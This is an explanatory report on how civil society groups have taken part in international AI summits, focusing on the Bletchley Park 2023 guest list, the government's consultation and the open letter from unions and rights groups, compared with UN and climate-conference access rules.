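# Civil society at the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

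## How outside groups take part in meetings between governments

At the international AI summits, heads of government, ministers and company executives discuss artificial intelligence and what states should do about it. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland plans to host one in June 2027. A summit usually ends with a declaration, a joint text that governments sign but that is not legally binding. At every summit so far, some non-governmental groups have said that the people affected by AI had no part in the decisions.

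| Place | Date | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris | February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | India AI Impact Summit |
| Geneva | June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | (not yet held) |

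The declared subject at Bletchley was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Only a handful of companies build such models, so the choice of subject favoured them as guests. A far less capable program that scores benefit claims can still cost a family its income, but a meeting about frontier models has no obvious place for that family.

### Civil society and affected communities

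Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions, charities and campaigns. Summit hosts often count universities and think tanks as well. Affected communities are the people on whom governments and companies use AI systems, or whose work those systems change, whether or not an organisation represents them. A union of data labellers belongs to both groups, while a policy institute in a capital city usually belongs only to civil society.

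Climate diplomacy has had longer than AI diplomacy to encounter the difference between speaking up for people and representing them. Human Rights Watch's *COP31* (2026), a statement ahead of the November 2026 UN climate conference in Antalya, argued that people displaced by climate change too often have no say over their own future. The statement drew on years of research, including interviews with displaced residents, so the organisation had good grounds for speaking. But those residents did not elect Human Rights Watch and cannot dismiss it, and a conference badge for its staff does not admit them.

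When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they listed the outsiders whose help they needed, with "civil society" separate from "local communities and indigenous peoples", according to a background note of about 2022 from the secretariat of the UNFCCC, the UN climate treaty. Some groups that attend the climate talks have proposed dividing themselves into "stakeholders" and "rightsholders", as another UNFCCC paper records.

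"Non-governmental organisation" (NGO) is an even looser label. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reported that a campaign coalition had counted 203 delegates with links to polluting companies and industry associations who came to Antalya through NGOs. The coalition opposes those industries, and being present does not prove influence. Still, companies can be represented through NGOs, because a non-profit trade association can qualify as one even where its member companies cannot. A host's announcement of hundreds of civil society guests therefore does not show whether anyone affected was among them.

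### Four older ways of letting outsiders in

The oldest arrangement is consultative status at the United Nations. Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states, to arrange to consult non-governmental organizations (NGOs) on matters within its field. The Charter makes no other provision for NGOs in the UN's work, as the news bulletin SUNS (1996) noted when governments last overhauled the system. The resulting rules are in ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), better known as resolution 1996/31.

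Only member states can grant the status, on the advice of a committee of 19 governments. An applicant must be at least two years old and have a headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution and leaders who answer to its members. It must also show, on request, that it has authority to speak for those members. Large organisations with a broad remit can obtain "general" status and specialists "special" status, while groups that can contribute occasionally go on a list called the Roster. Organisations with general or special status may observe ECOSOC's public meetings and submit written statements, which the UN circulates in full if they are no longer than 2,000 words for general status or 500 for special. Those with general status may also propose agenda items, but none of these groups can vote. Under the same resolution, taking part in UN conferences "does not entail a negotiating role".

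Written rules have not made entry quick or neutral. The UN's NGO committee approved 90 of 463 applications at its latest session, according to *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026) by ISHR, a Geneva group that campaigns for access to the UN. The committee approved 71 of the 102 new applications but only 19 of the 361 left over from earlier sessions. The "record low" rate of 5% that ISHR reports refers only to the leftover applications. The committee postponed 322 applications again, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Each question from a member state can postpone a decision, and China, Pakistan and India asked more than half of the questions. Two of the groups whose files the committee closed had applied nearly a decade earlier and had answered questions for over eight years before they stopped replying.

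The climate conferences admit observers separately and, on paper, more generously. The treaty text, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the participation of representatives of non-governmental organizations* (2017), admits any qualified body unless at least a third of the governments present object. According to UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status*, the treaty's secretariat checks the papers, a bureau of the conference gives provisional clearance, and the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of all the treaty's governments, formally admits the applicant. The COP has never refused an organisation that the secretariat recommended, and admitted organisations don't have to reapply each year. For-profit companies cannot apply. The main obstacle is a shortage of staff, which leaves some applicants waiting six or seven years. UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings*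 (2026) reports that the COP had admitted 4,081 organisations by the end of 2025 and that about 1,250 more applications were waiting in March 2026.

Observers can follow the plenary sessions and many of the working meetings on the text, but they have no vote, and governments can close informal meetings to them. Observers mostly speak through nine "constituencies", blocs of like-minded organisations that include business, environmental groups, trade unions and youth. Indigenous peoples' organisations got their own constituency in 2001, six years after the first COP, according to the UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies*. A bloc may not speak well for all its members. Two networks have represented the environmental constituency, but 82% of the environmental organisations at the 2021 conference in Glasgow belonged to neither, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's figures.

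Geography also skews attendance. At Glasgow, 73% of observers were nationals of the UN's "Western European and other" group, which includes countries such as Canada and Australia. At the 2025 conference in Brazil, the share was 37%, and Latin Americans made up about 43%. The UNFCCC secretariat links the shift to its practice of first assessing applications from the host's region and under-represented regions. Holding the event in Brazil was presumably also a major reason.

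Even at UN climate conferences, the host government can admit its own guests. The Turkish government issued nearly 14,000 guest passes for the Antalya conference, according to Bianet's *Unanswered questions at COP31*.

The World Summit on the Information Society is the AI summits' closest predecessor in subject. The UN convened it in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to discuss the internet and unequal access to it. ECOSOC status qualified NGOs to attend. Other groups applied to the summit's secretariat, and governments decided on their applications in a preparatory committee. Accredited groups could submit papers and speak in set slots, but governments negotiated and adopted the texts. Civil society groups at Geneva published their own declaration because they were unhappy with the official one.

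That summit did much to spread the word "multistakeholder", for a process in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society all take part, though not necessarily with equal power. The governments at Tunis wrote of each group acting in its "respective role" and kept decisions on public policy for themselves.

The G20, a forum of large economies, resembles the AI summits most closely in form, since it too has no charter and no permanent secretariat. It gives outside groups their own meetings. Business has the B20, trade unions the L20 and civil society the C20, and there are others for think tanks, women and youth. These engagement groups work with the country that holds the yearly presidency and submit recommendations. They have no right to sit in the leaders' negotiations, and the leaders need not reply. They do have a recognised channel that has lasted from one host to the next,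 though its usefulness depends on the presidency.

### The AI summits have no such rules

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out that international summits usually grow out of an organisation that already has a founding agreement and a secretariat. The AI series began as meetings and still has no such organisation behind it. Each host draws up the guest list, which Velasco and colleagues call host-driven selection.

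When the secretariat of a UN conference declines to recommend an outside group that has applied, it must give reasons and let the group respond. No standing rule requires the host of an AI summit to do the same. An invitation to the Paris summit also does not entitle a group to a place at the New Delhi summit.

The absence of rules can also help outsiders. A host can invite a group within days, even one that ECOSOC's committee has kept waiting for eight years, and no other government has the formal power to stop it. People disagree about whether hosts have used that freedom generously. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, describe the summits as typically invite-only, with a second day of closed talks between governments and industry and very few civil society groups present. They wrote as critics of the AI industry a month before the New Delhi summit,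 and offered a judgement rather than a count of participants.

### Levels of participation

"Taking part" can mean anything from attending a meeting to voting at it. The best-known ranking of degrees of participation is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had worked on federal programmes for run-down American cities and had seen officials call almost any contact with residents participation. She counted the bottom two of her ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, as no participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because residents may listen and speak but officials need not act on what they hear. Residents have some decision-making power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

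For meetings between governments, a shorter scale of five levels is enough:

1. **Being in the building.** At the mid-year climate talks in Bonn in 2025, 2,330 observers from 839 organisations registered. Organisations had put forward more than 12,000 names, on the UNFCCC secretariat's count.
2. **Speaking.** The climate constituencies took up 58 chances to address the main sessions at Glasgow.
3. **Shaping the agenda.** An NGO with general status can propose an item to one of ECOSOC's commissions, and the commission takes it up if two-thirds of the states present and voting agree.
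4. **Helping to draft the text.** Between the two information society summits, a working group of 40 people from governments, business and civil society wrote a definition of internet governance, which governments then adopted at Tunis.
5. **Agreeing to it.** At the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, each country sends two government delegates, one from employers and one from workers, and each of the four votes separately on new labour treaties.

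In Arnstein's terms, the first two levels are tokenism at best. The third is not much better, because states still decide whether to take up the item. Drafting comes close to partnership, and the labour vote actually transfers power, which may be why it is so rare. Velasco and colleagues use a similar range for countries at the AI summits, from attending and observing to negotiating and endorsing the final agreement. Among outside groups, companies have come closest to the top of this range. At Seoul, a group of AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but these were promises about their own conduct and gave them no share in the governments' declaration.

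Arnstein's ladder does not fit summits perfectly, because she was writing about residents affected by a city's plans, whereas most outsiders at a summit are organisations that speak for other people. An NGO can move up several levels of the ladder while the people it speaks for still take no part in the summit.

### Why governments want small meetings and outsiders want to be in them

Governments have practical reasons for limiting the number of participants. They can offer concessions more easily when no one in the room will immediately publish them. In 1996 ECOSOC's members did not want consultation to overburden the council or turn it into "a general forum for discussion". Velasco and colleagues similarly argue that a large and varied group at the AI summits is harder to manage, loses focus and may settle for weaker agreements. They concede that a select group looks less legitimate.

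These are good arguments for keeping the meeting small, but they do not settle who should attend. Velasco and colleagues want leading AI companies present because those companies build the technology. A union could reply that its members know what the technology does in the workplace, and that one more participant would hardly make the meeting too large to manage.

Outside groups attend for several reasons at once. The UNFCCC background note lists following the talks to give governments usable advice, informing the public, pressing for stronger results, and meeting officials and one another. At the AI summits, groups also fight over which subjects are discussed. Deshmukh and colleagues complain that the formal agreements cover a narrow set of future risks from the most advanced systems and contain far less on labour, competition or children's safety online. A group that arrives after the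 host has fixed the agenda can do little to change that.

Attending the summits also has drawbacks. Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether civil society should engage with them at all. They think the most winnable fights over AI are national or local, and that voluntary pledges can give an impression of progress while companies carry on as before. They still saw opportunities in New Delhi to challenge how the host and the industry framed AI.

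## How the guest list for Bletchley Park was made, 2023

In May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. On 7 June he announced the first summit, which opened less than five months later. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, listed key countries, leading technology companies and researchers as guests, but not civil society. Only Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, mentioned civil society in the release, saying he looked forward to a meeting of government, industry, academia and civil society.

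On 24 August the government announced the venue, Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* still listed the expected guests as governments, AI companies and research experts. It also named the two Prime Minister's Representatives who would lead the preparations over the remaining ten weeks or so. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. Jonathan Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government.

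### Why the subject was frontier AI

Six days after the summit, Clifford explained the choice of subject to MPs at a hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said developers were about to release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. According to him, neither the developers nor the government could predict what the new models would be able to do, and by default a very wide range of people would get access to them.

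The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of web pages for the event, narrowed the subject to the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing human control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national policy and existing international bodies, but said it did not mean to minimise them.

The government's decision to leave wider harms to other meetings is defensible, since the OECD and the Council of Europe, among others, were already working on them. But it also shaped the guest list. The government said it wanted participants "who have already done thinking in this area", which is about as close as it came to a public criterion. This favoured laboratories that tested models for dangerous capabilities over unions that had thought hard about automation, one of the risks left to other meetings.

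On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action;
- a process for continuing international cooperation;
- safety measures for individual organisations to take;
- subjects for joint research, including how to test models;
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world.

By this point the UK government was listing civil society among the guests. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had held a roundtable with civil society groups the week before, and the government said the summit's objectives built on early consultation. But formal engagement began only in the week it published the objectives. The groups at the roundtable, which the announcement did not name, may therefore have helped shape the agenda, while everyone who came later was responding to an existing one.

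### About 100 places

Clifford announced on the social network X that the meeting would have about 100 attendees, split roughly evenly between government ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and international civil society, Tech Monitor reported. He said the number was limited because Bletchley Park is small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, an article on the British technology news site UKTN. The limit meant "very tough decisions about invitations", he wrote.

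The size of the venue only partly explains why the meeting was small, since the government had chosen the venue. In an interview for UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), Viscount Camrose, who led on AI policy for the government, called the lack of space a "downside of Bletchley Park" but also thought it had imposed a useful discipline on the guest list and the agenda. The limit was therefore at least partly welcome, and the desire for focus probably did more than the lack of space to keep the meeting small.

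Many start-ups and investors also wanted to come. Clifford, an investor in start-ups, replied that the company places should go to those building the most powerful models. He denied that this would let the large companies "pull up the drawbridge", saying that the aim was to put them under more scrutiny than smaller firms.

That argument is a reason to summon the large developers, but it does not show who should question them. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". He argued that governments and companies do not know enough about the harms to assess them without the people who suffer them. Ekaterina Almasque of OpenOcean, a venture capital firm with an obvious interest in start-ups, wanted places for them.

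### The consultation before the summit

The government's answer to the shortage of places was to consult people elsewhere. It counted 24 events before the summit, with ministers at most of them and hundreds of participants in total. Four of the events were official preparations for the summit, each with a partner:

| Date (2023) | Partner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI | British strengths in AI safety and chances for international collaboration |
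| 12 October | British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences | AI for the public good |
| 17 October | techUK, the technology industry's trade association | Opportunities, risks and solutions within the industry |
| 25 October | Royal Society, the national academy of sciences | Future safety risks across scientific disciplines |

The government also worked with the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, and there were further meetings for business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks. None of the six named partners was a rights group or a trade union. The official event at the British Academy was a private roundtable, although the academy also held a free public debate on AI and work as part of the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events around the summit.

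People who were not invited could put questions to Clifford on X on 2 October and to Donelan on LinkedIn on 16 October. The government listed these two sessions and a livestream of the summit's opening speeches as public engagement.

The UK government published a summary of what participants had told it. They broadly accepted the risks on the summit's agenda but also raised harms that do not depend on the most advanced models, including deepfakes, fraud, discrimination and job losses, for example in the creative industries. Some wanted the government to engage directly with the public. Others warned that complicated rules would favour large technology companies over small firms. The summary also recorded a fair amount of praise for British leadership and the government's existing approach to regulation.

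According to the disclaimers, a view could enter the summary because many people held it or because one person had found it worth saying. The organisers did not ask participants for evidence or check whether they agreed with one another, and the government did not endorse any of the claims or attribute them to particular organisations. Readers therefore cannot tell how many participants were worried about discrimination, or whether anyone present had experienced it.

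The UK government had said that the results of the four official events would "feed directly into the summit planning". But it released the programme for both days of the summit on 16 October, before two of the events had taken place. Later contributions could have influenced how officials briefed the chairs, but could hardly have changed the session topics.

The planned agenda did go beyond misuse and loss of control, as one of the eight roundtables covered election disruption, bias and global inequality. The government also responded to the consultation by pointing out that its new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models, would study social harms. The consultation may have contributed to both decisions, but so may the earlier civil society roundtable or pressure from other governments, and the official account does not separate their effects.

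### Who was on the list

For most of October, people outside the government had to rely on leaks and on guests who announced themselves to learn who was invited. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reports that The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, tried and failed to obtain the list. The government published it on 31 October, the day before the summit. Critics therefore began complaining about the guests, including in that month's open letter to Sunak, before they could see the official list.

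The UK government named 46 bodies under "academia and civil society", 40 companies and related organisations, 27 governments besides its own, and 7 multilateral organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD, for a total of 120. Academia and civil society made up 38% of the list. Clifford's rough four-way split had implied about half, but he was counting people rather than organisations.

The government did not divide the 46 into groups. The table below sorts them by main activity, though several could reasonably go in another row.

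| Kind | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 24 | Alan Turing Institute; Berkman Center (Harvard); Blavatnik School of Government; British Academy; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Institute for Advanced Study; Liverpool John Moores; Mila; National University of Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Responsible AI UK; Royal Society; Stanford Cyber Policy Institute; Stanford; Université de Montréal; University College Cork; Birmingham; California, Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia |
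| Think tanks and policy institutes | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute; AI Now Institute; Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; Collective Intelligence Project; Partnership on AI; RAND Corporation |
| AI safety organisations | 6 | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute |
| Rights and public-interest groups | 3 | Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Mozilla Foundation |
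| Public agencies | 3 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; African Commission on Human and People's Rights; Technology Innovation Institute |
| Funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hard to place | 2 | Cohere for AI; Real ML |

More than half of the 46 entries are academic. Oxford University appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its institutes, and Stanford appears twice. About three-quarters of the entries are British or American. Only six are clearly based in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, regions that many campaigners call the Global Majority. The only African entry is a body of the African Union.

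The list includes no trade union and no association of consumers, patients or tenants. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI systems, probably comes closest to representing the people AI is used on.

Some of the government's labels are odd. It lists Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, as civil society, but puts the Omidyar Group, which also has a large philanthropic side, with the companies. It also puts Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with the companies. Cohere for AI was the research lab of Cohere, a company with its own entry. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

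ARIA, which Clifford chaired, is a British government agency, so it is not civil society by any ordinary definition. The list also includes the Blavatnik School, where Black was a fellow. A research funder and a school of government both have good reasons to attend such a summit, and there is no sign that either was invited as a favour. Correcting entries like ARIA's would barely change the civil society total, because some organisations would leave the category as others joined it, and none of those joining would be a union.

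Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, defended the selection before the same committee of MPs as Clifford. He said the invitations had been a matter of judgement about who should be part of the conversation, and gave no further criteria. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler told him that some organisations had felt left out, he answered that press reports had exaggerated a split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk. He argued that the civil society guests did not all belong to one camp.

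The guest list supports Mian's answer about which risks the guests study. It included the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the industry, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute also got a place, although one of its directors had publicly criticised the narrow focus on frontier AI. The list gives Mian much less support on the separate question of whether any of the guests could speak for the people exposed to those risks.

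The organisers also applied Clifford's rule for companies loosely. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, and 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. The guests included Sony, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the defence start-up Helsing, none of them known for building frontier models. Because the organisers found places for organisations on the edge of the subject, many of them companies, it is harder to explain the absence of unions by a lack of space or the need for focus.

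The host also decided which governments could attend. The list includes six of the European Union's 27 members, the same six that journalists had reported in early September as invited. It also includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not South Africa, although a week earlier UKTN had expected it to attend.

### Organisations without names

The list shows which organisations confirmed they would come, but not whom each one sent, how many people went or which sessions they could enter. About 150 representatives took part over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). That is about 50% more than Clifford had announced, but with 120 organisations besides the host, most must have sent only one person.

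In November 2023 a Member of Parliament asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list. The minister, Saqib Bhatti, pointed to the list of organisations, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). An invitation list could have shown whether a missing group had declined or had never been invited.

In January 2024 Andrew Western, a Labour MP, asked for the names of the people who had attended. Bhatti replied that a more detailed list would follow "in due course" and that officials were making sure it complied with data protection law. StreetGuide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), on a website that republishes parliamentary records, contains the exchange. The more detailed list does not seem to have appeared. In April 2026 the official page still listed only organisations, as it had on the eve of the summit.

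### Day one and day two

On the first day, which was the inclusive one, delegates split into mixed groups for eight roundtables after the opening speeches. Four covered risks, and four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about them.

Half the roundtable chairs came from bodies that the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists under academia and civil society: Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution. Schaake's group concluded that governments should bring a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, into bodies such as advisory boards. The scientists' roundtable also called for hearing from the public.

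Each roundtable opened with a presentation of the British government's own research. Clifford told MPs that in one presentation, researchers showed that a language model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested they were working class. The summit therefore discussed a harm of the kind that critics feared it would ignore, but no organisation of working people was on the guest list.

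The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported, so the official summaries are the main record. The British government discussed these with the chairs before publishing them, and they do not attribute views to individuals. In the overall Chair's Summary, issued on its own authority, the government acknowledged that participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy as frontier risks. The outsiders' arguments may well have contributed to that statement, but it did not commit any government to anything.

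Day two had, in Clifford's words, "a separate invite list". Sunak led one track for a small group. His first session included representatives of the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined by video, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). Frontier AI companies joined for the second session. The organisers had invited nine developers: seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

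Donelan chaired the other track, which was only for governments and open to ministers from all participating countries. China took part there but not in Sunak's sessions. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always meant to reserve those sessions for "like-minded" countries, partly because Chinese and Western AI companies do not serve each other's markets. The UK government's published summaries of the day's roundtables list only British ministers as chairs.

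Governments and companies reached the summit's most concrete agreement in Sunak's track. The nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory withdraw the next day. The Chair's Summary mentions "representatives from civil society" at the talks with leaders and developers but does not name or count them. When Clifford described the same talks to MPs, he mentioned only countries and companies. Civil society representatives were therefore probably in the building on day two and may have spoken, but they were not parties to the agreement.

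### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit's formal text was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It opens with the principle that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Governments had negotiated the text beforehand, and Clifford recalled that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed and signed it on 1 November, the same day as the roundtables, so the discussions with outsiders can have had little effect on the wording.

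The signatories agreed that no part of society can deal with the effects of frontier AI alone. They said that governments, businesses, academia and civil society all need to give the matter sustained attention, and that those who develop the most capable systems bear a particularly strong responsibility. Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, repeated the point to Parliament as technology minister. He claimed that the consultation had let a range of voices help shape "the key policy decisions", but did not identify a decision that they had changed.

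The passage describes civil society as one of several groups with work to do, but it does not give any organisation a role in later summits. South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next two. When MPs asked Clifford whether those summits would still focus on safety or cover AI more broadly, he said that the British had proposed safety summits and the hosts had accepted on that basis, but that the decision was up to the hosts.

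## The open letter of October 2023 and the government's answer

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak that called the event "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online. Other critics had already been complaining for weeks.

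### Complaints before the letter

Stephanie Hare, a researcher and broadcaster, called civil society "the ghost at the feast" in her part of Hüsch and colleagues' *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of six comments published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. She argued that the government's four official preparatory events could not replace the knowledge of unions, human rights organisations, children's charities and environmental groups. She pointed out that such groups had attended the US Senate's first forum on AI and contributed to drafting the European Union's AI Act. She suggested that the government spend some of its £100 million AI safety budget on adding seats at the summit.

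The Citizens, a non-profit, tried to obtain the guest list. About two weeks before the summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told it that not confirming attendees so early was "entirely normal for summits of this nature", according to Byline Times. Abigail Burke of Open Rights Group told the same outlet that technology companies had an interest in moving the discussion towards theoretical future harms because they profit from the systems already in use.

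The Labour Party, then in opposition, complained too. In PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*, the shadow technology minister Alex Davies-Jones said the government had told her party nothing about its plans. She said Labour had to rely on contacts in industry, universities and civil society, most of whom were also excluded. Peter Kyle, Labour's lead on science and technology, confirmed that neither he nor his frontbench colleagues had an invitation, though he was meeting many of the guests privately. The complaint indicates how little information the organisers were giving out a week before the event, although an opposition party is not civil society and a host government has no obvious duty to invite its rivals to talks with other states.

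### The letter and its signatories

The coordinators described the signatories by type, and journalists named more of them. The table combines examples from the TUC's press release, the version in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* for Connected by Data, and Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

| Kind | Examples |
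|---|---|
| International and foreign union bodies | International Trade Union Confederation; European Trade Union Confederation; UNI Global; AFL-CIO (United States) |
| British unions | TUC; Unite; Unison; Prospect; National Union of Journalists; United Tech and Allied Workers |
| Human rights and civil liberties groups | Amnesty International; Liberty; ARTICLE 19; Privacy International; Access Now; Big Brother Watch |
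| Consumer, children's and data groups | Consumers International; 5Rights; Open Data Institute; Worker Info Exchange |
| Technology organisations | Mozilla; AI Now Institute |
| Individuals | Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council; Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge; members of the House of Lords |

The union confederations made the letter's support look very large. The International Trade Union Confederation alone represents 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, and its European counterpart represents 45 million. These figures overlap, because national federations such as the TUC belong to both, and they include everyone the signatories represent, whether or not they had read the letter. Even so, the signatories had a much better claim than most of the summit's guests to speak for large numbers of workers.

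The letter is about 300 words long. Its signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They described the summit as a closed-door event that focused on speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They argued that AI was already harming millions of people. Their examples were dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and a few large companies squeezing out artists and small firms.

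The signatories asked that the communities most exposed to such harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. Taken literally, an equal seat would mean helping to draft the text or agreeing to it, the top two levels of participation. But the signatories did not ask for a specific number of places or propose how to decide who should speak for which community. They published the letter two days before the summit opened, when governments had already negotiated the declaration, so the demand could have had little effect on Bletchley itself. It was more useful as a reference point for later summits.

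### Statements from outside and inside the summit

Amnesty International (2023) also published criticism from Damini Satija, head of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, who said the agenda favoured the interests of the technology industry. The week before, Sunak had praised AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters. Satija answered that an earlier trial of such technology by the British welfare department had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. She also cited the Dutch tax authority's discriminatory system for detecting false child-benefit claims and said its victims were still waiting for justice.

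After the summit, her colleagues David Nolan and Hajira Maryam went further in Amnesty International's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They objected that the declaration mentioned human rights but not governments' existing obligations under human rights law. They also wrote that no human rights groups had attended, that a few civil society guests had been invited at the last minute, and that the organisers had worked with little transparency and under heavy industry influence.

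ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, demanded on the opening day that Britain halt and roll back mass surveillance systems. It described the civil society guests as "very few" and suggested that the government had chosen them carefully because of its enthusiasm for surveillance. It gave no evidence of this motive, and the invitation to Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, makes it less likely. Kak had organised a global study of how governments regulate biometric technology, and she was at Bletchley on both days.

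Some of the most useful criticism came from guests. On 1 November a group of them issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called on governments to enforce existing laws on AI and add new ones. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* lists the twelve signatories, seven organisations and five individual researchers. Together they were linked to about a quarter of the bodies the government had listed under academia and civil society.

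These statements mix four claims that are not equally well supported: that the organisers left groups out, that the agenda favoured remote risks over present harms, that companies had too much influence, and that the process was secret.

### Which groups were missing

The official list included 46 academic and civil society bodies, so Hare was wrong to predict that civil society would be left out. Her more specific prediction was nearly right, since the list included no unions, children's rights organisations or environmental groups.

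The AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed the open letter and appear on the guest list, Mozilla through its foundation. Their attendance shows that the organisers did not shut out civil society altogether. The letter's coordinators came close to claiming otherwise when they referred in their press releases to "the exclusion of civil society". The letter complained only of selective involvement, and an organisation can consistently accept an invitation while objecting that others did not get one. The two organisations' signatures probably help the letter's case, because neither was protesting about its own treatment.

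The guests who signed the joint statement made the same point, calling themselves "a limited few" who could not adequately represent the communities affected by AI. They asked for more voices, particularly from outside the Global North. Rebecca Finlay, who had chaired one of the roundtables, was much happier with the event. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* she praised a "remarkable civil society contingent", but also wrote that such gatherings reminded her of who was not in the room.

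Amnesty's account needs more qualification. Amnesty described the civil society guests as mostly British think tanks and academics. Academics did dominate, but American entries outnumbered British ones. Amnesty also said that no human rights groups attended, which depends on what counts as one. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was on the list, but states set it up. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil rights online, could reasonably count. No general human rights organisation like Amnesty was there. The list does not give the dates of the invitations, so there is no way to confirm from it that some came at the last minute.

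The complaint about workers holds up best. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that working people had yet to get a seat at the table, and nothing on the guest list contradicts her. A union could have declined an invitation, but the TUC is unlikely to have coordinated this letter after turning down a place. Computer Weekly reported that one of the guests, the Dutch digital minister Alexandra van Huffelen, said on the first day that she wanted more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits "to represent themselves".

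### Present harms and remote risks

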